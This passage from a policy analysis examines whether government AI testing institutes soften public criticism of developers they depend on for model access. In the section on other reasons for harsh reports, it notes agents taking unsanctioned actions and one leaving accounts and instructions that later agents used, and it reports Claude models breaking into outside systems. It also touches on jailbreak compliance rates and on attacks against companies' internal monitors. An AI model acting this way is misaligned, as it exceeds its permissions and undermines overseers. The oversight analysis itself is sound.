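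Fear of losing access could explain this restraint, but so could the institute's job. The government set it up to study models and said at the start it would take no responsibility for release decisions. Even with guaranteed access, a scientific body might prefer to publish measurements and leave judgements about companies to ministers. One test would be whether the institute still avoids plain facts about companies' conduct, such as the day a model arrived, once no company can take its access away.

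### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

The US centre can test open-weight models without permission. If dependence on developers makes it hold back criticism, its reports on those models should be harsher than its reports on partners' models.

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) criticised a developer it didn't depend on more openly than one it worked with. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. When CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT agent that summer, OpenAI released most of the details itself, after fixing the flaws.

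The comparison has several problems. DeepSeek's safeguards may have been worse. American companies had probably trained their models to resist well-known jailbreaks, so testing with a common one would make those models look strong. The upgraded Sonnet had done badly against US AISI's own jailbreaks in 2024, so results can depend as much on the attack as on the model.

The US centre belongs to a government that wants American AI to beat Chinese AI, so officials had a reason to publicise DeepSeek's faults even if the centre felt no pressure from OpenAI or Anthropic. The 2024 Sonnet report also came out under the Biden administration, and the DeepSeek report under Trump's. Both facts make it harder to attribute the difference between the reports to dependence.

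In June 2026, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. In July, the UK institute's website still carried a joint assessment with the centre of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. The officials may have approved this report because it was good news for American companies, or the British may have published it on their own initiative.

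The UK institute's own work on open-weight models doesn't show the same pattern. AISI reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Companies that sell access to closed models would not welcome evidence that free competitors were catching up. But AISI was measuring capability, so the result is little evidence of whether it criticises open models' safeguards more freely.

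A cleaner test would use an American company that publishes its weights and has no closed models to withhold. If testers were much harsher about its safeguards than about equally weak safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic, national rivalry could not explain the difference.

### Other reasons for harsh or gentle reports

Washington's relations with a company can change quickly. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later a Pentagon official replied that Anthropic remained a "supply chain risk". The US centre is part of Lutnick's department, so a critical report on Anthropic that month would have embarrassed him and pleased the Pentagon, for reasons largely unrelated to the centre's need for models.

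The UK institute also has to consider the US government. In July the House of Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, as quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). British officials might therefore avoid criticising an American company even if the company itself did not mind.

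Testers' careers may also affect how freely they criticise developers. TIME reported that the UK institute had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They may find it hard to criticise former colleagues, though they may also know where to look for faults. A legal right to test models would not change either of these effects.

Finally, a report may be harsher because the model really behaves worse. In the July incident, 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which could look like harsher treatment of Anthropic. By AISI's figures, these actions occurred in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 Sol runs (3%). If the runs were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.02, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. But one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later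 agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

### The case for cooperation

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that a company will tell a tester more if the tester cannot punish it. Engineers can admit that a filter is weak, share an unfinished defence and ask for help. If the conversation could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably let engineers disclose only what the law required, and faults would take longer to find and fix.

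The 2025 collaborations are good evidence for this. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied unfinished safeguards and special versions, and OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT agent within one business day. OpenAI credited "rapid feedback loops" with its government testers. The UK institute has since attacked the internal monitors that companies use to watch for misbehaviour by models, looking for weaknesses. A law that guaranteed access to released models might not cover systems like these.

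Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit tester, is also generous. After Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic gave METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it, according to Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. METR is private, but the terms show how much access a company may volunteer when it wants an outside investigation.

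The EU's experience only weakly supports the argument. Its AI Office waited weeks longer than the British for access to Mythos despite having legal powers, but it did not get that access by enforcing them.

Cooperation has a more mixed record when a company and its testers want different things. Both benefit from closing a security hole, but a finding that a model is too dangerous to release costs the company money. Public cases in which a voluntary government test led to a delay are harder to find. Under voluntary access, the UK institute also had only three working days with Opus 4.6 and no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The most impressive examples of cooperation come largely from the companies themselves, which had a strong incentive to choose successful ones.

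Ritchie expects the arrangement to get worse as models become more dangerous. Once the institute warns a company about a new risk, someone harmed later could use the warning as evidence of negligence, so the company might prefer not to be warned. If so, voluntary testing could work well for moderate risks but fail for severe ones.

A serious objection to adding a regulator is that companies might stop confiding in the institute for fear that their admissions would be used against them. Ritchie proposes separate bodies with strict limits on what the institute can pass on, which could protect frank technical discussions. The institute already withholds confidential information from Britain's competition and communications regulators, and banking faced a similar problem decades ago. But the stricter the limits, the less the regulator could use the institute's most important findings, so a severe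 danger would need an exception. Companies would know about it and might still be cautious.

Australia may provide the first direct comparison with the UK. Mayger (2026) reported in November, in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, that the government was writing laws to make companies report security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. The regulator could impose "significant penalties". If Australian evaluators get slower or shallower access than the UK institute does, that would support the case for cooperation, although Australia's smaller market and less experienced testers could also explain the difference.

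Even if cooperation gets testers better access, they may still hold back in public. They could give a company a blunt private warning and then publish a gentle summary. This may be the best outcome for the company's customers if it fixes the fault, but if it ignores the warning, they would be better off with a tester who was willing to say so publicly. That kind of criticism, of a company's conduct, is missing from most of the record.

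### Why published reports cannot settle the question

If one testing body makes 20 findings that embarrass its partner companies and publishes all of them, while another makes 40 and publishes 20, the two look the same from outside.

If F is the number of embarrassing findings and q is the share that testers publish, readers see

P = qF

The number of faults that testers publish doesn't show what share they held back unless readers also know how many the testers found. The Sonnet and Astra reports show that testers publish some criticism, so it is false that dependence makes them withhold all of it. But the reports can't show whether the testers published everything they found or only half. More published criticism would not settle the question, because the models might simply have had more faults.

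Testers' silence about a model is also hard to interpret, because the unpublished results may be reassuring, as they reportedly were for Gemini Ultra.

Outsiders can detect softened criticism more easily than omitted criticism. If the institute and the developer both publish accounts of the same test, as with Astra, an outsider can compare the institute's report with the developer's system card and see whether one leaves out a number. This comparison cannot reveal a finding that both leave out.

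The UK institute writes a plan and a draft report before each test. An auditor with security clearance could compare these with the full results, the messages to the company and the published report. The auditor could then count the unpublished findings and ask why they were left out, without revealing any of them. The audit would miss tests that the institute chose not to plan because it expected the company to object, so someone would have to interview the staff about those.
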